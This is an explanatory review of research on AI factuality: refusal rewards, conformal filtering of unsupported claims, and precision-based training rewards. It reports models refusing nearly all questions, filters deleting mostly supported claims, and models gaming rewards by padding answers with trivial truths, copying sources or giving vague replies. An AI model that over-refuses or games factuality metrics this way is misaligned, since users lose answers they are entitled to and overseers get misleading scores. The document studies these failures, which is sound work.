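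Rewarding refusals in training can make a model refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal. A model that maximized this reward would refuse only when its chance of being right was below 5%. Instead, the trained model refused 99.9% of all questions and got none right. With no reward for refusing, the same training produced 49.3% right answers, so about half of the refusals were on questions that the model could have learned to answer.

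The collapse did not happen when the model was first trained on 5,000 worked examples of searching from a stronger model, so that it could earn rewards by answering from the start. It still lost many right answers, though, because the reward for refusing was the same for easy and hard questions.

Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the reward for refusing by question. They first estimated p, the model's chance of answering correctly, by testing a version that had not learned to refuse. The basic reward for refusing is 1 − p^γ, where p is at least 0.05 and γ, which they call the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, refusing a question with p = 0.9 earns about 0.02, and refusing one with p = 0.05 earns about 0.45. During training, the reward also falls if the model refuses more often than these estimates imply and rises if it refuses less often.

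The table shows average results on three sets of multi-step questions, after the worked examples.

| Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Adapted to the question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Both rewards prevented about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions. The fixed reward also lost 6.4 right answers, while the adapted reward lost 2.3, which lowers the break-even value of k from 0.39 to 0.15. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 55.9% to 66.2% with the adapted reward.

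The advantage is smaller when the model refuses more. With γ = 1, the adapted reward gave 45.8% right answers and 15.9% wrong ones, compared with 43.8% and 14.1% for a fixed reward of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many refusals came after the search had found sufficient evidence, so the loss of right answers is only an indirect measure of needless refusal.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data, as Trust-Align and GRACE do, was unreliable in this setting. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model without worked examples refused 52.2% of the test questions, and its share of right answers fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. The model with worked examples refused only 1.8%.

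### Adding irrelevant text to sufficient evidence

Another remedy is to give the model more practice at answering from untidy evidence. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, divide the work between a searcher, which collects documents, and a generator, which answers or refuses. The generator earns a reward for refusing when the evidence is insufficient, but only for a correct answer when it is sufficient. The searcher earns a reward when the evidence is sufficient and the generator answers, so a generator that refuses too readily also deprives the searcher of rewards for good searches.

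Park and colleagues explain the problem with a simple model. Each set of evidence has a difficulty h between 0 and 1, and the generator answers only if h is at most some threshold θ. If all the sufficient evidence in training has difficulty b or less, raising θ above b brings no additional right answers but makes the generator accept more insufficient evidence. The best threshold in training is therefore no higher than b, so the generator will later refuse evidence harder than b even when it is sufficient.

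Their solution is to add irrelevant or loosely related documents to sufficient evidence. The answer is still there, so refusing gets no credit. They prove that giving these harder examples enough weight in training moves the best threshold above b, provided the generator can answer some of them correctly. This is also a plausible remedy for the instability that Sato and colleagues observed when they added redundant text, though neither study tested this. Adversarial training on documents, discussed later, also supplies difficult examples.

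Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with and without the added documents. Leaving them out lowered the average share of exactly correct answers on seven benchmarks from 47.2% to 44.6%, and scores on the individual benchmarks fell by 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points. During training, the generator without the added documents was also less likely to answer when it should have.

The researchers had switched refusals off for the benchmarks, so the 2.6-point loss does not measure needless refusals. It suggests that a model that refuses to answer from hard evidence during training misses the chance to learn how to use it. About 100 more training steps that rewarded only correct answers raised the average by another 0.7 points, so learning to refuse may still have had a small effect on the answers.

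The evidence on refusals during training is weaker because the software counted the documents as sufficient if one of them contained the expected answer as a string of text. A document can contain the right name or date without supporting the answer, so some refusals counted as needless may have been correct.

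## Deleting claims that evidence does not support

Deleting individual claims instead of refusing to answer can keep the parts of an answer that the documents support. Conformal filtering, the best-studied method of this kind, also lets a developer choose how often the remaining answer must be free of unsupported claims. In experiments from 2026, strict settings deleted most of the answer, and most of the deleted claims had support.

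### How the threshold is set

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method for answers that a model writes from memory. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, adapted it to retrieved documents. First, a language model splits the draft answer into short claims that can each be checked separately. The software then scores every claim. Feng and colleagues' score for a claim c in answer to a question x is

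R(c) = max over d of [sim(x, d) × sim(c, d)],

where d is any of the retrieved documents and sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning, with negative values counted as zero. A claim gets a high score if some document resembles both the question and the claim.

To set the threshold, the developer needs a calibration set, a collection of earlier questions and answers in which a person or a model has labeled every claim as supported or unsupported. For each of the n answers, the software records the highest score that any unsupported claim received. It sorts these n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

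k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where 1 − α is the target, such as 90%, and the brackets mean rounding up. From then on, the system deletes every claim that doesn't score above this threshold, and a model joins the remaining claims into prose.

The guarantee is that

P(every remaining claim is supported) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee assumes that the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. The new answer's highest-scoring unsupported claim is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of being among the lowest k is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores raise the threshold, so the filter deletes more claims.

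### Five claims and two thresholds

Suppose the town pool's price list includes prices for adults and children and a rule that children under eight need an adult with them, but no holiday hours. The calibration set has nine answers. The highest-scoring unsupported claim in each scored 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.57, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.80. The threshold is the eighth score, 0.66, for an 80% target and the ninth, 0.80, for a 90% target.

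| Claim in the draft | Supported? | Score | 80% target (0.66) | 90% target (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult swim costs £6 | Yes | 0.92 | Kept | Kept |
| A child's swim costs £3 | Yes | 0.84 | Kept | Kept |
| The pool is open on Easter Monday | No | 0.71 | Kept | Deleted |
| Children under eight need an adult | Yes | 0.62 | Deleted | Deleted |
| The pool opens from ten to four | No | 0.48 | Deleted | Deleted |

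With the lower threshold, the answer still contains an unsupported claim, so it is one of the failures that an 80% target allows. The higher threshold removes both unsupported claims, but it also removes the supported rule about young children. It keeps 40% of the claims, whereas a perfect judge would have kept 60%. A threshold of 0.95 would remove every claim.

*IntroConformal* (2026) gives a real example from a system that checks descriptions of images. The claim "There is a wine glass on the table" was true, but the filter deleted it because it scored 0.927 and the threshold was 0.940. The two false claims in the same description scored 0.696 and 0.385. A much lower threshold could have removed both and kept the true claim, but the threshold had already been set from calibration data.

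### Early results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, and labeled the claims by hand. Their best practical way to score a claim was to count how often it reappeared in five other answers to the same question. In short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, and removed around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, it raised that share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only about a tenth.

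Deleting an error does not correct it, however. In one of the mathematics problems, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number i and got the second one wrong. The filter removed the faulty step and left that term of the sum unsolved, so the user gets a sound start but no final answer. Training that rewards a model for supported claims could in principle teach it to avoid the error.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves, the average share of answers without false claims was close to the target, but the share varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points. A developer who calibrates once on a few dozen questions could therefore fall noticeably short of the target.

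### Questions that need several searches

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, September 2026) applied the method to a system that searches Wikipedia up to three times per question and rewrites its query after each search. Rehman and Yeh used two older small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, and scored claims by their similarity to documents, as Feng and colleagues had done.

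Without filtering, 55.6–76.0% of responses were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. With filtering, the share was 88.7–91.3% for a 90% target and 95.8–97.2% for a 95% target, so the filter fell short of its target by at most 1.3 percentage points. The next table shows how much of the answers remained. The non-empty rate, which is the share of responses that keep at least one claim, is the equivalent of coverage here.

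| | Non-empty, 90% target | Claims kept, 90% target | Non-empty, 95% target | Claims kept, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 60.6% | 32.4% | 22.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 66.5% | 41.1% | 31.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 40.5% | 51.4% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, HotpotQA | 51.8% | 27.9% | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions | 32.0% | 19.7% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
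| GPT-4o mini, TriviaQA | 78.0% | 60.3% | 48.4% | 31.1% |

Even at the 90% target, between 22% and 68% of the questions would have gone unanswered. At 95%, GPT-4o mini answered only about one in ten questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

These percentages are imprecise because each dataset had only 60 questions, 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. Rehman and Yeh averaged over 100 random divisions, but all of them used the same 60 answers. The same model also wrote the answers and labeled the claims, so its labeling errors affect both the threshold and the results.

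The small calibration set probably made the losses at 95% worse. With 30 answers, the formula gives k = 30, so the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the set. One unsupported claim with an unusually high score can then raise the threshold enough to remove every claim from most answers. The guaranteed rate is also 30/31, or 96.8%, rather than 95%. A larger calibration set would avoid this extra strictness. The steep losses at 90% have a different cause, since the formula there gives 28/31, or 90.3%, which is close to the target.

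### An empty answer counts as fully supported

An empty response contains no unsupported claims, so it satisfies the guarantee, and a system that deleted every claim would score 100%. Measuring how reliable the remaining answers are requires excluding the empty ones.

For GPT-4o mini on HotpotQA with a 95% target, 97.2% of responses counted as fully supported, but 89.2% were empty and counted automatically. Only 10.8% of responses contained anything, and 8.0% (97.2 − 89.2) were both non-empty and fully supported. So about 74% of the answers that a user would see were fully supported, far below the 95% target.

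Rehman and Yeh report 78.5% for the same quantity because they calculate the rate separately for each random division and then average. Both figures are based on about three non-empty answers per test set. For the same model and dataset, the rate was 85.1% at a target of 92.5%, so the stricter target seems to have made the non-empty answers less reliable. With so few answers, the difference could be chance, but the results show that the guarantee doesn't apply to non-empty answers.

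GPT-4o mini did even worse on Natural Questions, where only 71.7% of its non-empty answers were fully supported at the 95% target. The other four configurations did better at the same target, with 91–94% fully supported for Llama and 95% for GPT-4o mini on TriviaQA.

### Letting the system decide when to search again

More flexible searching did not remove the problem. In October 2026, Rehman and Yeh followed up with *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, in which the model looks at what it has found and decides whether to search again, up to a total of three searches. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Luna, again with 60 questions from each of the three datasets.

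At the 95% target, deletion left at least one claim in 17.2–60.2% of answers and kept 10.7–43.2% of claims. At the 90% target, it left at least one claim in 51.2–79.6% of answers and kept 34.4–69.7% of claims. Of the answers that still had claims at the 95% target, 89–96% were fully supported, so they were more dependable than GPT-4o mini's had been on two of the datasets.

The figures for GPT-6 Luna on HotpotQA show how the tradeoff changes as the target rises. They are per 100 questions, calculated from the published averages.

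| Target | Fully supported answers | Answers with an unsupported claim | Empty answers | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 81.4 | 18.6 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 80.8 | 16.9 | 2.3 | 92.6% |
| 90% | 70.7 | 8.9 | 20.4 | 62.3% |
| 95% | 34.7 | 1.7 | 63.5 | 23.6% |

Moving from no filter to the 90% target removes about 11 fully supported answers and about 10 flawed ones. That is worthwhile if a flawed answer does at least 1.1 times as much harm as a fully supported one does good. Moving from 90% to 95% removes another 36 fully supported answers and only 7 more flawed ones, so the break-even ratio for that step is 5. These ratios make the filter look better than it is, because they ignore the claims missing from answers that survive.

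The newer model didn't clearly reduce the loss. At 95%, GPT-6 Luna kept fewer claims than Llama on HotpotQA (23.6% against 27.1%), slightly fewer on Natural Questions, and more on TriviaQA. Both systems used the same small similarity model to score claims, which left little room for a better answer-writing model to improve the result. The comparison is rough because each model also labeled its own claims.

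### When new questions differ from the calibration set

The guarantee can fail when questions or answers differ from those in the calibration set. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (March 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on 50 examples that GPT-4 had written for Mohri and Hashimoto's study, then used it on answers from small open models. The share of responses without false claims often fell below the target, especially in mathematics. The filter did much better when the calibration answers came from the same model as the test answers. A developer who replaces the model therefore needs to label a new calibration set.

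Chen and colleagues also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with distractors, false claims that a model had written to look plausible. The share of flawless responses fell sharply as the proportion of claims replaced rose from 10% to 25% and then 50%. Adding distractors to the calibration set as well returned the share to the target, provided the developer did not underestimate how common distractors would be. But this raised the threshold so much that far more answers ended up empty.

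In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same tradeoff on medical questions. They calibrated their own version of the filter on easier questions and tested it on harder ones. The target was 90%, but only 82% of responses in one group were free of false claims. Resampling the calibration set to resemble the harder questions raised this to 94%, but the share of claims kept fell from 55% to 27%.

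A method can also meet its target on average but miss it for some types of answers. When Noh and colleagues applied the basic method to medical answers with an 80% target, it met the target overall. But among the answers most at risk of containing false claims, only 73% were free of them after filtering, compared with 84% of low-risk answers. Setting a separate threshold for each group brought both close to 80%.

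The labels are also a weak point. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to decide which claims were factual, and it agreed with two graduate students on 76.5% and 77.0% of 200 claims. The students agreed with each other on 73.0%, so the model was no worse a judge than a person. But if careful people disagree on about a quarter of the claims, a 95% guarantee only means that one judge would usually accept the whole answer.

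### Weak scores or missing evidence?

The October results suggest that missing evidence explains only a small part of the loss. Before filtering, evidence supported 87.7% of GPT-6 Luna's claims on HotpotQA. At the 95% target, the filter kept 23.6% of the claims, and 97.1% of those were supported. Out of every 100 claims, it therefore deleted about 65 supported ones and 12 unsupported ones.

By the same calculation, 75–85% of the deletions were needless across the six combinations of model and dataset. These figures are approximate because the published averages weight long and short answers differently. They also depend on the models' own labels and leave out claims that a model never drafted because its search had found nothing. Still, missing evidence can explain at most a quarter of the deletions, and some of those claims were presumably wrong.

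Chen and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They always gave the model reference text meant to be sufficient, such as a person's Wikipedia page for a biography, so an empty answer was always a failure. At high targets, every scoring method they tried kept only a small share of the true claims.

They also measured sufficient correctness, the share of responses that contain enough correct information to answer the question. An answer can fail this test because the filter deleted something essential or because the draft never contained it. To separate these causes, they looked only at drafts that had passed the test before filtering. After filtering, these drafts passed more often than filtered answers overall, especially in mathematics and on Natural Questions. So some of the unhelpful answers were already inadequate before filtering.

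A claim's similarity to a passage is a poor measure of whether the passage supports it. A sentence with the wrong date resembles the passage nearly as much as one with the right date. In the September study, raising the target from 80% to 95% for GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions lowered the share of remaining claims that had support from 87.1% to 82.1%. That share should have risen if the similarity score were a good measure of support.

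The September score is especially weak on questions that need several steps. Suppose someone asks where the director of a certain film was born. If the page about the director's childhood doesn't mention the film, it barely resembles the question, and a claim taken from it gets a low score even though the page fully supports the claim. The October system instead measures a passage's similarity to the query that found it. This may be why Llama's claim retention on HotpotQA was 27.1% in the October study and 8.4% in the September one. But retention on Natural Questions was slightly lower in October, and Rehman and Yeh did not design the two studies as a comparison.

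Using a larger verifier does not reliably help. When Chen and colleagues had language models score the claims in biographies, larger Llama models did better, but larger SmolLM2 models did not, and larger Qwen3 models sometimes did worse. At a 95% target, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, preserved as many sufficient answers as the 32-billion-parameter one.

The verifier kept more true claims when it was given the reference text, when it was asked for a number instead of a yes or no, and when several scores were averaged. On biographies, a specialized model with only 184 million parameters matched or beat the language models. It had learned to judge whether one text implies another, which is closer to the task than judging how similar they are. On mathematics, the language models kept more true claims than the specialized model did.

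Noh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that better filtering can recover much of the loss. They compared methods on the same medical answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the same evidence.

| Target | Claims kept, basic method | Claims kept, Noh and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 30% |

Both methods met their overall targets. Noh and colleagues had three large models estimate the probability that each claim was true, and combined the estimates. Their filter sorts the claims from most to least probable, multiplies the probabilities in that order, and keeps claims until the product falls below a threshold. For example, claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80 give products of 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.73, so a threshold of 0.90 keeps the first three. They set this threshold separately for different groups of questions.

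Since they changed the scores and the thresholds together, the table doesn't show how much each contributed. In a separate test, though, they retained more claims with a plain average of several models' scores than with one model's scores, and still more with their weighted combination. They also prove that more accurate scores bring retention closer to what perfect scores would allow, provided that few claims lie near the threshold. Yet even their method deleted 70% of the claims at the 95% target.

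Part of the remaining loss comes from requiring the whole answer to be flawless. If an answer has ten claims and errors are independent, each claim must be 99.5% reliable for the whole answer to be correct 95% of the time. *CiteGuard* instead limits the average share of unsupported claims among those the filter accepts. With a limit of 10%, it kept 86–92% of the supported claims on FEVER and Natural Questions and reduced the unsupported share from 28–31% to below 10%. This guarantee is much weaker, because an answer with ten claims could still contain an unsupported one, and the user would not know which.

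## Rewarding supported claims, and the pull towards short answers

A filter deletes unsupported claims after a model has written them. Training can instead teach the model to write fewer of them, usually by rewarding it for the share of its claims that evidence supports. But the model can raise that share by saying less as well as by making fewer mistakes.

### Two claims or twenty

Suppose a short answer makes two safe claims, both supported, and a long answer makes twenty, 18 of them supported. If the score is the percentage of claims that are supported, the short answer gets 100% and the long one 90%, although the long one contains nine times as many supported claims. If k is the harm of an unsupported claim relative to the value of a supported one, the long answer is worth 18 − 2k and the short one 2. The long answer is better if k is below 8.

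Researchers call the share of supported claims in an answer its factual precision. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if the new claim is more likely to be supported than the average claim already there. If every claim is already supported, adding another can lower precision but not raise it. As Huang and Chen (2024) note in *FactAlign*, a model could score very highly by giving only the one statement it is most confident about.

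The usual correction is to add a measure of recall, meaning how much of the expected information the answer contains. Wei and colleagues did this in 2024 with F1@K, the measure for their LongFact benchmark of questions that need long answers. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, give the formula. If an answer has T claims, F of them supported, then

P = F/T, R = min(F/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R),

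where K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. An answer with no supported claims scores 0.

| | Two claims, both supported | Twenty claims, 18 supported |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 90% |
| F1@2 | 100% | 95% |
| F1@20 | 18% | 90% |
| F1@64 | 6% | 43% |

The long answer scores higher whenever K is 3 or more, but the score itself depends heavily on K. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) cites LongFact scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Nobody knows how many facts a question calls for. *VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of claims that models make on a type of question, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which gives a lower K.

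F1@K also counts a trivial supported claim as much as an essential one. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead collects the facts relevant to each question and gives more weight to the important ones, such as the core details of a biography.

### What a precision reward teaches

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B to write long factual answers. The model answers from memory. Software then splits each answer into claims and checks them against web search results. A claim earns credit if evidence for it exists, even though the model didn't use that evidence and the reader doesn't see it.

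The researchers found that rewarding precision alone could teach the model to write much shorter and less detailed answers. The model could also write accurate, detailed responses that didn't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then added many correct facts about immigration law.

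Their solution was a reward with three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

The first term rewards precision, the second detail, and the third relevance. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance.

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also favors longer answers over shorter ones of the same precision, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. In the example above, the two-claim answer gets 2/3, or 0.67, and the twenty-claim answer gets 18/21, or 0.86. The advantage of adding claims soon shrinks. A flawless answer gets 0.95 with 20 claims and 0.98 with 40.

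The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
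| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In these runs the precision reward didn't reduce detail, perhaps because of the 1 in the denominator, but it did make answers less relevant. Rewarding detail as well made them even less relevant. The model trained for precision and detail had the most accurate answers in the table, with 63% more supported claims than the original, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. Many of the extra claims were general statements that had little to do with the question.

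The researchers rewarded their main model for precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail. It made half as many unsupported claims and 23% more supported ones, and its win rate stayed above 50%. So training a model to support its claims doesn't have to make answers shorter or less helpful, at least according to automatic judges. The researchers did not have people check the results.

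The pull towards short answers is clearer in an earlier stage of the same training. For each question, the researchers had the model write ten answers and trained it to imitate the one with the highest precision. Average precision rose to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Some of that change may come from the new format, in which the model reasons before it answers. When the researchers later trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, they used only pairs in which both answers were similar in length, because the more precise answer tends to be shorter.

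### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a reward without partial credit. A verifier compares the whole answer with passages from the web. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any. Training also penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. As in the previous study, the model answers from memory.

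The table compares this binary reward for Qwen3-8B with a graded one based on VeriScore, the claim-by-claim check from *VERISCORE*. PopQA has short factual questions and GPQA has difficult multiple-choice ones. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares the quality of open-ended answers.

| | Original | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
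| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The binary reward made answers shorter. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims the model dropped were wrong or unsupported.

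On short questions, the model learned to abstain, declining 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. By the published rates, it gave up about 2 right answers per 100 questions on PopQA to avoid 44 wrong ones, and about 5 on GPQA to avoid 22. The trade is worthwhile on PopQA if a wrong answer does at least about 0.05 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and on GPQA if it does at least about 0.2 times as much. When told to always give its best guess, the model was as accurate as before, so it had not forgotten the answers.

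General skills held up too, though the researchers partly ensured this by stopping training if any general test score fell by more than 10%. The binary reward's advantage was smaller for Qwen3-4B, whose AlpacaEval win rate started at 41.7% and ended at 43.0% with the binary reward and 38.4% with the graded one.

### Why the two rewards differ

A graded reward can rise without the model correcting anything. Suppose an answer has ten claims, two of them wrong, so its precision is 80%. Adding ten obvious truths raises that to 90%. Under the binary reward, the padded answer still gets 0. Padding an answer that has no errors also earns nothing, and could introduce an error. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes the padding problem in a medical model that was penalized for the share of its claims that were false. The model diluted its errors with true statements of little value, so its developers gave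 claims different weights.

Chen, Asai and colleagues found that their graded reward encouraged irrelevant facts and vague, trivially true statements. They then tested which features of the binary reward prevented this. Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail score with a 50% threshold still led to worse answers. So did rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted, because the model added accurate but less relevant statements. A 0–10 rating of the whole answer also failed, because the model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated more highly. The reward therefore seems to need to judge the whole answer and give no partial credit.

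The comparison may be unfair to graded rewards in general, because the version that Chen, Asai and colleagues tested apparently had no relevance term. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found that adding one raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%.

The binary reward also strongly favors short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being free of contradictions, independently of the others, an answer with two claims earns the reward 90% of the time and one with twenty claims only 36% of the time. The penalty for departing from its original behavior restrains the model. In one test, the model could earn rewards with brief, uninformative answers when the penalty weight was 0.001, but not when it was 0.003. The researchers trained the main 8-billion-parameter model with the lower weight, so a developer probably has to find the right weight for each model.

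### Not contradicted is weaker than supported

A claim can go uncontradicted because no retrieved passage mentions the matter. In the swimming pool example, the price list gives no holiday hours, so it doesn't contradict a guess that the pool opens from ten to four on Easter Monday. That guess would earn the binary reward, though it would fail an evidence requirement. If the search returned only irrelevant pages, almost any answer would earn the reward.

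The weaker test doesn't penalize a true claim when a search finds no evidence for it, so it is less likely to teach the model to leave out correct information that is hard to find online. Chen, Asai and colleagues evaluated the long answers with a stricter test than they used in training, checking whether evidence supported each claim. By that test, 37.5% of the claims still failed, so the training reduces unsupported claims but cannot replace an evidence requirement.

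### Vague answers on a benchmark

Benchmarks can reward saying less in the same way. FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim in it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of unhelpful answers that pass this test. In one example, the user asked for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a detailed report. The answer called wind energy renewable and clean and added that "it has some challenges too".

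Judge models therefore also check whether each answer addresses the request, and count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. Jacovi and colleagues report that this lowered scores by 1–5%. The published averages fell by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%.

The correction is probably small because all three judges had to agree to disqualify an answer, so they removed only the worst ones. The correction also reflects how often ordinary models avoid a request, and a model trained to maximize the uncorrected score might avoid requests far more often.

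The benchmark kept this rule when it changed its judges. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published these corrected scores in December 2025:

| | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |

Developers have since replaced these models, and the new scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because the judges have changed. Newer models in the table did not reliably score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored well below GPT-5. The judges are also imperfect. On 320 answers that people had rated, one judge agreed with the human rating 76% of the time and the other 72%.

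Cheng and colleagues also tested models with questions about images, scoring errors and completeness separately, which makes the tradeoff easier to see. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers and included the essential facts in 59.9%. Gemini 3 Pro avoided contradictions less often (57.3%) but included the essential facts more often (68.4%).

### Rewarding the content a question needs

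Several studies from 2026 specify what an answer should contain, to prevent short or padded answers. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two large models list the required and optional points for each question, then merged the lists. Their content score, rubric coverage, is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer includes. Optional points add at most 0.2, and only if the answer includes every required point.

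Two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, were each trained with different rewards. Half of the training questions came with documents. The support reward was all or nothing, and one unsupported sentence was enough to fail an answer, even if that sentence would have passed the contradiction test. Each cell below gives the Qwen result, then the DeepSeek one.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Content score | Factual sentences |
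|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% / 20.6% | 45.9 / 36.4 | 16.0 / 19.4 |
| Support | 41.2% / 51.2% | 33.4 / 16.3 | 11.7 / 8.6 |
| Support, detail, preference | 30.8% / 49.6% | 41.8 / 22.3 | 19.9 / 8.9 |
| Support, content | 25.8% / 49.9% | 48.0 / 45.7 | 23.0 / 17.3 |
| Support, content, preference | 27.3% / 38.2% | 49.9 / 46.1 | 24.9 / 17.8 |
| Content | 9.7% / 14.9% | 54.6 / 52.8 | 36.0 / 34.5 |

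Rewarding support alone roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but it removed 27% of the factual sentences from Qwen's answers and 56% from DeepSeek's. This is a much worse tradeoff than Chen, Asai and colleagues found with their contradiction test. Penalizing claims merely for lacking evidence may partly explain this, but the models and training also differed.

General rewards for detail and preference, adapted from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, restored the length of Qwen's answers but not DeepSeek's. Adding the content score worked better for DeepSeek, which kept nearly all of its gain in support and covered more of the required points than before training. Qwen also covered more, but lost most of its gain in support. The method can therefore preserve length and content, but the loss of support varies between models.

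The support reward also affected work that had nothing to do with evidence. In creative writing, Qwen's win rate against a fixed rival fell from 20.8% to 10.8%. When the support reward was combined with rewards for content and preference, the win rate rose to 29.2%.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found that rewarding content without accuracy makes answers wordier and less accurate. When they also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, answers became shorter and covered about as much of the required content. On two sets of medical questions, this raised the win rate against the original model from 10.6% to 68.0% and from 22.1% to 74.1%.

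A model that answers from retrieved passages can also take the shortcut of copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that rewarding the share of supported sentences encouraged copying, empty sentences, refusals and shorter answers. Crediting the model for supported sentences it had written itself improved support without these side effects.

### An independent check

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be more factual, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. With about a tenth of the original training, that method raised precision on biographies only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. With so little training, this doesn't refute the original result, but it shows that the gains are not easy to obtain.

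Claims that a method preserves helpfulness also need checking. Amatya and colleagues reproduced the gain in accuracy on biographies reported for FLAME, an older method that favors answers with higher precision. But in their reproduction, FLAME's AlpacaEval win rate against a model with ordinary training was 37.7%, compared with the published 51.2%. They had to replace some components that the original team had not released, which may explain part of the gap.

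They then trained the same Llama model with all five methods and gave it the same four tests. With two exceptions on long answers, none of the methods significantly improved on the original model. Irrelevant claims also inflated the scores. When they removed supported claims that had nothing to do with the question, precision fell by 4–15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

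## Agents that may report only what their checks establish

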